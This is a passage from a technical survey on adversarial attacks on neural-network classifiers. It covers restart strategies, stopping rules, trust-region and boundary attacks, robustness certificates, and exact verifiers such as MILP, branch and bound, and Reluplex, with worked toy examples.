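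For an attack, the prior has to include the possibility that the input is robust, in which case p is exactly zero. The conclusion an evaluator can draw from failed restarts then depends almost entirely on how small they think p could be on a non-robust input. Say an evaluator assigns a probability of one half to the input being robust, and then sees 1,000 restarts fail. If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 on a non-robust input, the probability that this input is non-robust drops to about 0.1%. If non-robust inputs resemble the ten-coordinate model, it drops only to 49.6%.

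A similar problem affects test sets, where p differs between inputs. Suppose one start succeeds with probability 1/2 on half the inputs and 1/1,000 on the rest. Ten restarts succeed on almost all of the first half and about 1% of the second. Ten more add only half a percentage point to the total success rate. An evaluator could easily mistake this for convergence, although the attack has missed existing adversarial examples for nearly half the inputs.

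### When to stop

The minima that failed runs reach help indicate how many remain to be found. If 100 runs keep returning to the same five minima, there are probably few left, whereas 90 different minima suggest that there are many more. *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods* (Boender and Rinnooy Kan, 1985) turns this idea into formulas. It treats each run as a random draw that returns a given minimum with probability equal to the relative volume of its basin. The number of basins and their volumes are unknown, so both need a prior. The paper takes every number of minima from 1 upwards as equally likely and, for a given number, every division of the space into basin volumes as equally likely.

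After N runs that have found w distinct minima, the expected values are

total number of minima: w(N − 1) / (N − w − 2)

unseen share of the space: w(w + 1) / ( N(N − 1) )

The unseen share is the combined volume of the basins that no run has hit, so it is also the probability that the next run finds a new minimum.

| After 100 runs | Estimated total | Estimated unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 distinct minima | 5.3 | 0.3% |
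| 90 distinct minima | 1,114 | 83% |

Even in the first row, the posterior probability that the search has found every minimum is only 74%. Boender and Rinnooy Kan say that no such method can give an absolute guarantee when the number of minima is unknown.

Their simplest rule is to stop when the estimated total number of minima rounds to w. This requires more than 2w² + 3w + 2 runs, which means more than 67 for five minima and over two million for all 1,024 in the ten-coordinate model. Under another rule, if missing a minimum is as bad as making c more runs, the attacker continues while the estimated unseen share is above 1/c. With w = 5 and c = 100, the search stops after 56 runs.

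Boender and Rinnooy Kan tested four stopping rules on standard functions with up to ten minima. On the ten-minimum function, three of the rules stopped too soon, and the fourth ran for about twice as long as necessary. In *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020), a study of atoms in crystals, the rounding rule could also stop too soon. It required 92 runs for a problem with six minima, but a third of the trials of that length would still have missed at least one. The theory predicts a similar failure rate, since the posterior probability that all minima have been found is about 63% when 92 runs have found six.

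These formulas use only N and w, not how often each minimum came up. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds something new is the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) adapts it for restarts of a clustering algorithm. Suppose 100 runs return one minimum 96 times and four others once each. The Good–Turing estimate is then 4%, against 0.3% from Boender and Rinnooy Kan. It does not need their prior, but it varies a lot when runs are few, and a rule based on it alone may stop too soon.

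To apply either method to a neural network, the attacker has to decide when two runs have reached the same minimum. This is difficult in thousands of dimensions, where runs that stop early or oscillate may all end at different points. The number of distinct minima, w, then equals the number of runs, N. In that case Good–Turing gives an unseen share of 100%, and Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formulas no longer apply because they require N to exceed w by more than a few runs. Even when the unseen share is tiny, it can contain the only adversarial basin.

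### Choosing where to start

Boender and Rinnooy Kan note that the theory holds for any distribution of starts, not only the uniform one, provided that the volume of a basin is replaced by the probability that a start falls in it. A better distribution can greatly reduce the number of starts needed. In the ten-coordinate model, starting from random corners of the box instead of random interior points raises p from 3⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ and cuts the number of starts from 177,000 to about 3,100.

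Minimum-norm attacks can use the best perturbation found so far to choose new starting points. Croce and Hein start the first run at the clean input and draw each later start from a sphere around it. The sphere's radius is half the size of the current best perturbation or half a set threshold, whichever is smaller. In the one-dimensional model without a threshold, the first run ends at −0.5, so the sphere is the two points −0.25 and +0.25. Starting at +0.25 leads to the true minimum at +0.2, so p is 1/2.

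An attack can also start on the far side of the decision boundary and work back. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, attack classifiers that take a vote among the k nearest training examples, including some that compare examples by their representations inside a neural network. They observe that adding random noise to the starting point does not fully solve the problem of local minima, so their attack runs once from near the clean input and once from near each of the q closest training examples of another class. Starting near another class makes it much easier to find some adversarial example, though they acknowledge that a smaller perturbation may exist. According to *GSBAᴷ* (2025), attacks that see only the predicted label and aim for a particular class also usually start from an image of that class.

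With several classes, the attacker can aim each run at a different wrong class, as the MultiTargeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) does. Each run then has a different objective as well as a different path. In a toy example from that paper, two ordinary restarts succeed 75% of the time, as the restart formula gives for p = 1/2, while the targeted version always succeeds. Ordinary runs could all move towards the same unpromising class. Targeting each wrong class avoids this, but the number of runs grows with the number of classes.

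Random pixel noise also has the weakness that it often barely changes the classifier's scores. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, therefore choose starts whose scores differ widely. For each restart, they draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, take two gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of scores, and begin PGD from there. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the score vectors of two starts was 6.41, compared with 0.38 for uniform noise, and the attack became stronger with the same amount of computation. Starts with different scores seem more likely to lie in different basins than starts with nearly identical scores, though this is not guaranteed. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) pursues the same diversity without restarts, by changing the direction of the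 steps.

Evaluating a start takes much less computation than descending from it, so attackers can also try many starts and discard the weak ones. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) compares several starting directions and keeps the one along which the decision boundary is closest. Boender and Rinnooy Kan describe a version that runs local search only from a fixed fraction of the sampled points, those with the lowest objective values. If an attacker draws ten random points in the one-dimensional model and descends only from the one with the lowest margin, the chance of success is at least 92%, compared with 33% for a single random start. But screening can also discard a good start. For example, it would favor −0.3, which has a margin of 0.4, over 0.12, which has a margin of 0.96, even though only 0.12 leads to an adversarial example.

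Any rule that concentrates the starts can reduce p to zero. Suppose the kink in the one-dimensional model is at 0.3 and the slope beyond it is steep enough to put the nearest adversarial example at 0.4. Croce and Hein's two starting points, −0.25 and +0.25, are then both to the left of the kink, and every restart returns to −0.5. Carlini and Wagner draw their starts from the whole ball of radius 0.5 and would succeed one time in five. An attacker can guard against this by choosing starts in several ways. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025) describes a winning entry that used 150 rounds of 20 parallel runs. In each round, one run started from the original data, one from the best state so far and the other 18 from random mixtures.

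## What is proved about trust-region attacks

At each step, a trust-region method minimises a simple model of the objective inside a ball around the current point. The attacker can solve this small problem globally even when it is non-convex. In general, however, the search as a whole is only guaranteed to find a stationary point.

### The loop

Let f be the objective, for example the margin, and let x be the current point. A step s leads to x + s, and the usual model predicts that the objective there will be

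m(s) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·s + ½ s·Hs

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f at x, or an approximation to it. The attacker relies on the model only for steps of length at most Δ, the radius of the trust region. Kao, Ko and Lu (2020), in *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation*, print the standard loop, which they take from Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*. Each round goes as follows:

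1. Minimise m(s) over all steps with ‖s‖ ≤ Δ. This is the trust-region subproblem.
2. Evaluate f at x + s, and divide the actual decrease, f(x) − f(x + s), by the predicted decrease, m(0) − m(s).
3. Move to x + s if this ratio is above a small threshold, which must be less than 1/4. Otherwise stay at x.
4. Cut Δ to a quarter if the ratio is below 1/4. Double it, up to a fixed maximum, if the ratio is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region. Otherwise keep Δ.

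A ratio of 1 means the model's prediction for the new point was exact, and a negative ratio means the objective went up. The loop rejects steps with a negative ratio, so the objective never rises from one point to the next, whereas it can rise in PGD with a fixed step size.

### Solving the subproblem globally

If H has a negative eigenvalue, the model curves downwards in some direction. The subproblem is then non-convex and can have a local minimiser that is not the global one. Over a Euclidean ball, however, there is a simple test for the global minimiser, which Jorge Moré and Danny Sorensen developed in the early 1980s. A step s with ‖s‖ ≤ Δ is a global minimiser if, and only if, some number λ ≥ 0 satisfies

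(H + λI)s = −∇f(x)

λ(Δ − ‖s‖) = 0

H + λI has no negative eigenvalue

Here I is the identity matrix, so adding λI raises the curvature by λ in every direction. It is easy to see why these conditions are sufficient. Together, the first and third imply that s minimises the convex function m(s) + ½λ‖s‖² over the whole space. Any other step p in the ball therefore satisfies

m(p) ≥ m(s) + ½λ( ‖s‖² − ‖p‖² )

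The last term cannot be negative, because either λ is zero or s lies on the surface of the ball, so no allowed step is longer than s.

For example, take H = diag(−2, 2), the gradient (1, 0) and a radius of 1. Without its constant term, the model is s₁ − s₁² + s₂². The third condition requires λ ≥ 2. The first gives s₂ = 0 and s₁ = −1/(λ − 2), so the step gets shorter as λ grows, and its length equals the radius at λ = 3. The global minimiser is therefore (−1, 0), with value −2.

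The point (1, 0) is also a local minimiser, with value 0, and descent from (0.6, 0) ends there. It satisfies the first two conditions with λ = 1 but fails the third, because H + I = diag(−1, 3) has a negative eigenvalue.

The test depends on the shape of the region. A Euclidean ball has a single constraint, ‖s‖² ≤ Δ², whose multiplier λ adds the same upward curvature to the model in every direction. A box, such as a ball in the maximum norm L∞, has a separate limit for each coordinate, and minimising a non-convex quadratic over it is NP-hard. This can be shown with any graph by giving each vertex i a coordinate sᵢ between −1 and 1 and minimising the sum of sᵢsⱼ over all edges. The sum is linear in each coordinate separately, so it reaches its minimum at some corner of the box. Each corner divides the vertices into two groups, and the sum there is the number of edges minus twice the number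 that run between the groups. The minimum therefore gives the largest possible number of edges between two groups, and finding that number is the NP-hard problem max-cut.

The same difficulty affects L2 attacks that enforce the pixel range inside the subproblem, because that range is a box constraint. A linear model avoids the difficulty, since its minimiser over an L∞ ball is just the sign step of PGD.

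### The convergence theorem

The standard theorem for the whole loop makes these assumptions:

- f is bounded below, and its gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved.
- The model uses the true gradient, and the matrices H stay bounded.
- Every step achieves at least a fixed fraction of the predicted decrease available along the negative gradient within the region.
- The threshold for accepting a step is positive.

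The gradient then tends to zero, so every limit point of the iterates (a point they keep returning arbitrarily close to) is first-order stationary. This holds even if the subproblem is solved only crudely.

Solving the trust-region subproblem nearly globally gives a stronger result. If f is twice continuously differentiable, H is its true Hessian, and the set of points with an objective no higher than at the start is bounded, then at least one limit point of the iterates is second-order stationary, meaning that the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature. This excludes ordinary saddle points, but every local minimiser in the interior qualifies. The theorem covers unconstrained problems. Versions for convex constraints, such as a perturbation budget, replace the gradient with a measure that accounts for the constraint.

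The one-dimensional model shows that the ratio gives little information about the global minimum. A search that starts at 0 with a radius of 0.05 steps left because the margin has slope 2. The radius doubles each time, so the search visits −0.05, −0.15, −0.35 and −0.75, crossing the wrong boundary at −0.5. The ratio is exactly 1 at every step because the margin is straight there. Starting with a radius of 0.3 doesn't help, although the region then contains the adversarial example at +0.3. The local model predicts a margin of 1.6 there, while the true margin is −1.2. The loop misses this error because it evaluates only the point it steps to, −0.3, where the prediction is correct.

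For ReLU networks, even the first-order guarantee can fail because the gradient jumps at kinks. One example is f(u, v) = |u| − v/10, which a small ReLU network can compute. If the standard loop starts at (1, 0) with a radius for which the first step reduces u by 0.75, that step succeeds and the radius doubles. The next step overshoots the kink at u = 0, so the loop rejects it and shrinks the radius. A pattern of two rejected and two accepted steps then repeats, each time at one-eighth of the previous scale. The iterates converge to about (0, 0.129), which is not a stationary point because increasing v would still lower f.

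### Gradient steps of adaptive length

*Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) uses the trust-region loop as an attack. The objective is the score of the correct class minus the score of one other class, which is chosen at the start. To choose it, the attack divides each score difference by the length of its gradient, which gives a linear estimate of the distance to that class's boundary, and takes the class with the smallest estimate. The search begins at the clean input. The attack multiplies the radius by a fixed factor when the ratio is above 0.9 and divides it by the same factor when the ratio is below 0.5.

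As Yao and colleagues point out, the Hessian of a ReLU network's scores is zero almost everywhere, so they can omit it. The trust-region model is then linear, and its minimiser is a step of length Δ against the gradient for an L2 region, or a sign step of size Δ for an L∞ region. The attack is therefore ordinary gradient descent with an adaptive step length. It has the same basins of attraction as gradient descent and always starts from the same point.

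The printed algorithm also departs from the standard loop. (Its formula for the ratio subtracts a quantity from itself, so the comparison below uses the definition in the text, which is the usual one.)

| The theorem requires | The attack |
|---|---|
| a gradient without jumps | uses ReLU networks in most tests, whose gradients jump at kinks |
| rejection of steps that fail to lower the objective | accepts every step, and adjusts only the next radius |
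| a radius that can shrink towards zero | sets a lower limit on the radius |
| a run that continues indefinitely | stops at the first misclassification |

The theorem therefore doesn't cover the attack as printed. This may not matter to an attacker who has already found an adversarial example. Even if the theorem did apply, it wouldn't limit the size of the perturbation, because neither the objective nor the constraints include distance from the clean input. Only short steps and early stopping keep the perturbation small. In the one-dimensional model, with an initial radius of 0.1 that doubles after each success, the attack visits −0.1, −0.3 and −0.7, and returns a perturbation of size 0.7. The minimum is 0.2, and the boundary on the left is only 0.5 away. Overshooting like this may partly explain why, in the L2 tests on ImageNet, the largest perturbations were bigger with the adaptive radius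 than with a small fixed one. The main benefit Yao and colleagues claim is speed, with results similar to the Carlini–Wagner attack in as little as 1/37 of the time.

For networks with smooth activation functions, such as Swish, Yao and colleagues keep the Hessian H and solve the subproblem with the Lanczos method. This method searches only a small subspace, usually the one spanned by the gradient, H times the gradient, H² times the gradient and so on. It can miss a useful direction if the gradient has no component along it. For example, with H = diag(−2, 2) and the gradient (0, 1), the subspace contains only multiples of (0, 1), and the lowest value in it is −0.25. The global minimum over the unit ball is −1.125, at (±0.97, −0.25). A component of exactly zero is unlikely in practice, and a small random change to the gradient removes the problem. Yao and colleagues tested this second-order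 version with the radius fixed at 1, so they tested the quadratic model but not the adaptive loop.

An attacker who sees only the network's outputs can fit the trust-region model to sampled values of the objective. *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) does this with an existing algorithm, BOBYQA (Bound Optimization BY Quadratic Approximation). A full quadratic in n variables has 1 + n + n(n + 1)/2 coefficients, or about 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image, and determining them all would take as many queries. BOBYQA uses far fewer samples and, among the quadratics that fit them, picks the one whose second-derivative matrix has changed least since the previous round. Its memory use still grows at least quadratically with the input dimension, according to *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted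 Black-Box Attacks* (2020).

Ughi and colleagues therefore optimise small batches of variables in turn, 50 at a time for large images, and limit the number of queries for each batch. For high-resolution images, they first change whole blocks of pixels together, then progressively smaller ones. These measures make the attack practical but move it further from the theorem's assumptions. Convergence proofs for such methods require sample points spread out well enough for the model's gradient to become accurate as the region shrinks, and a run with a fixed number of queries may stop before this happens. Even a complete run would only approach a stationary point.

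### Following the boundary

The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) minimises the distance to the clean input x directly. It starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, which may be far from x. In the experiments, the starting point is the closest sample, in L2 distance, that the model assigns to a different class. A binary search of up to ten steps between this sample and x finds a point near the decision boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary towards x.

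Let z be the current point and g the margin. Each step δ solves

minimise ‖z + δ − x‖ over δ, subject to

∇g(z)·δ = −g(z)

‖δ‖₂ ≤ Δ

z + δ is within the pixel range

The first line uses the norm in which the attacker wants the perturbation to be small. The first constraint puts the new point on the boundary according to the linear approximation at z. Brendel and colleagues print this constraint without the minus sign, which makes no difference at a point exactly on the boundary. The objective here is exact, and the trust region limits the error in the linear approximation of the boundary, whereas in the standard loop it limits the error in an approximate objective.

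For the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, this step problem is convex, because the distance is a convex function of δ, and a plane, a ball and a box are convex sets. So any local minimiser of the step problem is global, even with the pixel limits included. The attack also works in L0, but the number of changed pixels is not a convex function of δ, so this argument doesn't apply.

Solving every step globally still doesn't make the final answer global. The boundary is curved, and it can come close to the clean input in several places. Suppose an input has two coordinates, u and v, the margin is

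g(u, v) = 1 − u²/4 − v²

and the clean input is (0, 0.2). The boundary is an ellipse, and its nearest point is (0, 1), at a distance of 0.8. But (0, −1), at a distance of 1.2, is closer than all the boundary points near it. An attack that starts below the ellipse and takes short steps along the boundary can end there, even if every step is optimal.

The boundary can also have separate parts. In the one-dimensional model it consists of the points −0.5 and +0.2. If the available misclassified samples are −0.6 and +0.7, starting from the closest sample, −0.6, leads to −0.5, while starting from +0.7 would have led to the closer boundary point, +0.2. Brendel and colleagues report that their attack matched or beat standard attacks in almost all of their tests, but their method doesn't establish how close its results are to the minimum.

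### When a local answer is provably global

The attacker can sometimes prove that no closer boundary point exists, but the proof requires a bound on the margin's curvature. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses such bounds for L2 perturbations of networks with smooth activation functions.

Let f be the score of the correct class minus the score of one target class, and suppose that no eigenvalue of its Hessian, at any input, is below −K. Let z be a boundary point at distance D from the clean input x, with z − x perpendicular to the boundary, as it must be at a local minimiser. The theorem of Singla and Feizi then amounts to a simple test. If

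K·D ≤ ‖∇f(z)‖

then no point with f ≤ 0 is closer to x than z is.

The proof is close to that of the Moré–Sorensen test. Set μ = D/‖∇f(z)‖ and consider the function ½‖p − x‖² + μf(p) of a variable point p. Its gradient is zero at p = z. Its curvature is at least 1 − μK in every direction, and the test ensures that this is not negative. The function is therefore convex, and z minimises it over the whole space. At any point p with f(p) ≤ 0,

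½‖p − x‖² ≥ ½‖p − x‖² + μf(p) ≥ ½‖z − x‖²

so p is at least as far away as z.

In the ellipse example, K = 2, and the gradient has length 2 at both (0, 1) and (0, −1). At (0, 1), K·D = 1.6, which is less than 2, so the test proves that this is the nearest boundary point. At (0, −1), which is not the nearest, K·D = 2.4 and the test fails.

The same inequality works for the budget problem. Suppose z lies on the surface of an L2 ball of radius ε, and the direction of steepest descent at z points straight outwards. If Kε ≤ ‖∇f(z)‖, then z minimizes f over the ball. For a quadratic objective, this is the Moré–Sorensen test again, with λ = ‖∇f(z)‖/ε. In the earlier example, the gradient has length 3 at (−1, 0) and length 1 at (1, 0), so only (−1, 0) satisfies the inequality, which there requires a length of at least K = 2.

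But a global minimiser can fail the test, especially if K is too large. If the attacker can prove only K = 4 for the ellipse, K·D is 3.2 even at (0, 1), so the test is inconclusive. Minimising ½‖p − x‖² + μf(p) with the largest permitted μ, here 1/4, still gives a lower bound of 0.68 on the distance, while the true distance is 0.8.

The difficulty is therefore finding a good value of K. Singla and Feizi derive a formula for a network's Hessian and bound it using the weights and the largest possible second derivative of the activation function. They note that the bound can be large for ordinary networks, especially deep ones, so they add it as a penalty during training to keep it small. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, they report provably closest adversarial points in 44.17% of cases for networks with two layers, 22.59% with three and 19.53% with four. These networks are small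 by current standards. ReLU networks have kinks, so they do not satisfy the condition for any finite K, and Singla and Feizi treat them separately.

### Bounds close to the boundary

If the nearest point is out of reach, the attacker may still be able to bound the error. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, follow a straight line from the clean input, in the direction in which the margin initially falls fastest, and measure the distance t at which the line first meets the boundary. The true L2 distance d cannot be larger than t. Brau and colleagues prove that, for any ρ above √2 and up to 2, it also cannot be much smaller, provided the input is close enough to the boundary:

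t/ρ ≤ d ≤ t whenever d < σ(ρ)

The argument assumes that the boundary is smooth. When the clean input is near the boundary, the gradient at that input points almost directly towards or away from the nearest boundary point. A small piece of the boundary is also nearly flat, so a line from the input in almost the right direction meets it at a distance only slightly longer than the shortest one. A smaller ρ gives a tighter estimate but requires the input to be closer to the boundary.

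The proof assumes that the margin is infinitely differentiable, that the boundary is bounded, and that the gradient is nonzero everywhere on it. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that networks do not satisfy these assumptions in general, but argue that a function that does can replace the network on the relevant inputs. They also give a lower bound on σ, which at ρ ≈ 1.461 is about 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by the largest curvature there.

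This distance can be very small. In the ellipse example, the formula guarantees the estimate only for inputs within 0.07 of the boundary. In the one-dimensional model, the curvature at the kink is infinite, so the formula gives no guarantee. There t = 0.5 and d = 0.2, and their ratio is larger than the theorem allows for inputs close enough to the boundary.

An evaluator must know σ to use t/ρ as a certificate. Checking that t is below σ would then be enough, since d is at most t. But computing σ for a real network requires knowing its gradient and curvature throughout a neighbourhood of the boundary, so Brau and colleagues estimate it as the smallest distance at which t/d exceeds ρ in a sample of test images. For d, they use the best result of three attacks, which is only an upper bound. If all three attacks miss a closer adversarial example, t/d looks smaller than it is, and the estimate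 of σ can be too large. Within the estimated radius, the supposed lower bound t/ρ was at or above the distance to a known adversarial example for 0.12% to 0.54% of inputs, depending on the dataset. The theorem guarantees the lower bound for inputs sufficiently close to the boundary, but when σ is estimated, the bound for a particular image is empirical.

### A certificate that depends on a global solution

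Kao and colleagues use a local solver to compute what they call a certified radius. The first part of their classifier reduces an image to a few features, usually five, each between 0 and 1. They replace the rest of the classifier with Bernstein polynomials, which blend its outputs at a regular grid of points into smooth functions. A least-squares solver starts from the clean image's features and looks for a point on the decision boundary between the two highest-scoring classes. The solver is Levenberg–Marquardt for L2 and a trust-region method called dogbox for L∞. The radius R is the distance from the starting features to the point the solver returns.

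R is the distance to one particular boundary point, so it is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. It is a safe certificate only if no other boundary point is closer. The method therefore needs the global solution of the minimum-distance problem, which a local solver doesn't guarantee. On the one-dimensional model, the same procedure would move left from 0 to −0.5 and "certify" a radius of 0.5, although there are adversarial examples just beyond 0.2.

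A global least-squares solver alone would not fix this. It minimises the errors in a system of equations, and these do not include distance, so every boundary point that satisfies the equations is an equally good solution, however far away it is. The equations also require the two leading classes to have probability ½ each and all other classes to have probability zero. This excludes the nearest boundary point if it gives a third class a probability of, say, 10%, as it may. When there are more than two classes, no point satisfies the equations exactly, because the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, never returns exactly zero.

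Kao and colleagues prove a proposition about robustness, but it establishes only that some positive radius exists within which the prediction stays the same. This is true of any continuous classifier at an input where the scores all differ, and it doesn't show that the computed R is such a radius. They also acknowledge that the Jacobian of the equations, their matrix of first derivatives, is singular, which can make the solution inaccurate, and that transferring a radius from features to images requires that the first part of the classifier never increases distances. Each skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, can double the factor by which distances can grow, and the base model is a 110-layer residual network, a design built around such connections.

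Kao and colleagues check their certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images against the accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The certified accuracy is lower, as it should be, but the true robust accuracy could be lower than both. We also cannot tell from two overall percentages whether the radius is valid for each image.

With only five features, computing a sound lower bound seems feasible. On any box, a Bernstein polynomial lies between the smallest and largest of its coefficients for that box. If all the coefficients of the difference between the two leading scores are positive, the box contains no boundary between those classes. An algorithm could split the feature space into smaller and smaller boxes, discard those that pass this test, and use the distance to the nearest remaining box as the lower bound.

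## Exact solvers and the proof of a global minimum

An exact solver proves that its answer is the global minimum. For a ReLU network and an L∞ budget, it could do this by solving a linear programme on every affine piece, but there may be exponentially many pieces. Every exact solver can guarantee an answer only if it has enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a claim by the developers of the solver PyRAT that it always settles a question about a ReLU network "given enough time".

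### One binary variable per neuron

Consider a neuron with input z and output y = max(z, 0). Suppose that z stays between l and u for every allowed input, with l negative and u positive. These limits are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. With a binary variable a, which can only be 0 or 1, four linear inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y = z and the neuron is on. If a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and the neuron is off.

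The other operations in a simple ReLU network are already linear, and so is an L∞ budget. Minimising the difference between the correct class's score and one wrong class's score is therefore a mixed-integer linear programme, meaning that everything in it is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. The attacker solves one for each wrong class and keeps the lowest result. To find the minimal perturbation instead, the attacker makes the radius a variable, requires the margin to be at most zero, and minimises the radius. (An L2 budget adds a quadratic constraint, which needs a more general solver.)

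Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake took this approach in their verifier MIPVerify. According to *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), MIPVerify uses Gurobi, a commercial solver, to minimise the margin. If the minimum is positive, the network is robust on that input. Otherwise the minimiser is an adversarial example.

For a first-layer neuron, the pre-activation bounds are the value of w·x + b at the clean input, plus and minus ε‖w‖₁. For deeper layers, interval arithmetic applies the same rule to the ranges of the previous layer's outputs. These bounds are safe but get looser with depth, because they let every neuron take its extreme value at the same time. If both bounds have the same sign, the neuron never switches and needs no binary variable. Some solvers therefore run a fast bounding method before the slower search, according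 to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025).

Loose bounds slow the solver down without changing its answer, but bounds that are too tight can make the answer wrong. In the one-dimensional model with a budget of 0.3, the neuron's input is z = x − 0.1, which ranges from −0.4 to 0.2. Suppose a faulty calculation gives an upper bound of u = 0.05. The inequalities then exclude every x above 0.15, the lowest remaining margin is 0.4 at x = −0.3, and the solver wrongly certifies the model as robust.

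### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is designed to avoid checking most of the on-off patterns. It maintains an upper and a lower bound on the minimum margin. The upper bound is the lowest margin found so far, usually by an ordinary attack such as PGD. The lower bound comes from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every solution the original allows and more. The true minimum lies between the bounds, so the lowest margin found can exceed it by at most the gap between them.

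The usual relaxation lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear programme, in which the neuron's output can be anywhere in a triangle:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

If the solver starts the one-dimensional example with crude bounds, l = −1 and u = 1, the relaxation has its minimum at x = 0.3. There it sets y to 0.6, although the real neuron outputs 0.2. The lower bound is 1 + 0.6 − 14 × 0.6 = −6.8. PGD from the clean input gives an upper bound of 0.4, so the gap is 7.2.

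The solver now splits on the neuron. If the neuron is off, x lies between −0.3 and 0.1 and the margin is 1 + 2x, so the linear programme's minimum is 0.4, at x = −0.3. If the neuron is on, x lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the margin is 2.4 − 12x, so the minimum is −1.2, at x = 0.3. Neither case contains a relaxation. The lower of the two minima, −1.2, is a lower bound for the whole problem, and x = 0.3 attains it. The gap is therefore zero, and −1.2 is the proven global minimum.

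In a larger problem, the solver keeps splitting the remaining cases. It discards a case when its lower bound is no lower than the best margin found. A verifier that only checks whether a negative margin exists can stop earlier, when every lower bound is positive or an attack finds a negative margin. The search must end because the linear programme is exact once every neuron is fixed.

The number of splits needed depends heavily on the problem. With the tight bounds −0.4 and 0.2, the relaxation of the one-dimensional model gives −1.2 without a split. The ten-coordinate model built from ten copies of it needs no split either. A single linear programme finds its one adversarial corner, which took PGD about 177,000 random restarts to find.

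The networks that encode logic formulas behave in the opposite way. For each input, the relaxation allows the term |xᵢ − ½| to equal ½ anywhere between 0 and 1, and at the centre of the box no clause adds a penalty. The relaxed minimum is therefore −½ for every formula, satisfiable or not, so the solver has to split, in the worst case exponentially many times.

### Why a relaxation alone is not an attack

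The minimiser of a relaxation need not be an adversarial example, because the neuron outputs that come with it may be impossible. Take an input x between −1 and 1, two identical neurons y₁ = y₂ = ReLU(x), and the margin

g = 0.4 + y₁ − y₂

The neurons cancel, so the margin is 0.4 everywhere. But the relaxation treats each neuron separately. At x = 0, it can set y₁ to 0 and y₂ to ½, which gives a lower bound of −0.1. Running the network at x = 0 gives a margin of 0.4, so the relaxation has not found an attack, and its negative bound does not prove robustness.

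A solver can still try to lower the upper bound by running the network at such a point, and perhaps by starting PGD from it. Only the real network's output gives a valid upper bound.

Splitting on y₁ settles the question, but only if the solver then updates the bounds on y₂. When x ≥ 0, both neurons are on and the margin is 0.4. With the old bounds, the solver could still set y₂ to ½ at x = 0, and the lower bound would stay at −0.1. Better bounds within a single relaxation also help, but only to a limited extent. Jia and Rinard cite work by Salman and colleagues suggesting that methods that relax a network layer by layer face an inherent barrier to tight verification.

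### Bound propagation with branching

Solving a linear programme for every case is slow when a network has many thousands of neurons. The fastest current solvers instead use bound propagation, which needs mostly matrix multiplications and runs well on graphics processors. Bound propagation puts a straight line above and below each ReLU, then substitutes these lines backwards through the network to get a linear function of the input that is never above the margin. The minimum of this function over a box can be computed from a formula, without solving a linear programme.

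The line above is the upper side of the triangle. For the line below, y ≥ αz is valid for every α between 0 and 1, so the method can choose α. In the example with two identical neurons, the substitution gives

g ≥ 0.4 + αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.1 + (α − ½)x

Over the interval from −1 to 1, the lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.1 − |α − ½|. Choosing α = 0 or 1 gives −0.6, and α = ½ gives −0.1, the same as the linear programme. Gradient ascent can find α = ½. Local search is a safe way to improve the proof because every α it visits gives a valid bound, so stopping early only makes the bound weaker.

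This is the α in α,β-CROWN. The β stands for multipliers that bring the split conditions, such as "this neuron is on", into the same calculation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the team's description of the whole solver. It combines bound propagation with branch and bound, adds cutting planes (further inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of neuron outputs), and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. The solver won the 2026 competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

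### Reluplex and the search for the smallest radius

Reluplex, one of the earlier exact solvers, extends the simplex method for linear programmes. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to differ from the ReLU of its input, then tries to correct the mismatch. Only if repeated corrections fail does it split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. For a fixed radius, it either returns an adversarial example within that radius or proves that none exists.

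*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses these answers in a binary search for a minimal perturbation. The search keeps two radii. The lower one starts at zero, and Reluplex has proved that no adversarial example lies within it. The upper one is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, starting with one from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Each query tests a radius between the two. A proof that there is no adversarial example within that radius raises the lower radius, and a counterexample reduces the upper one. The search stops when they differ by less than 10⁻³.

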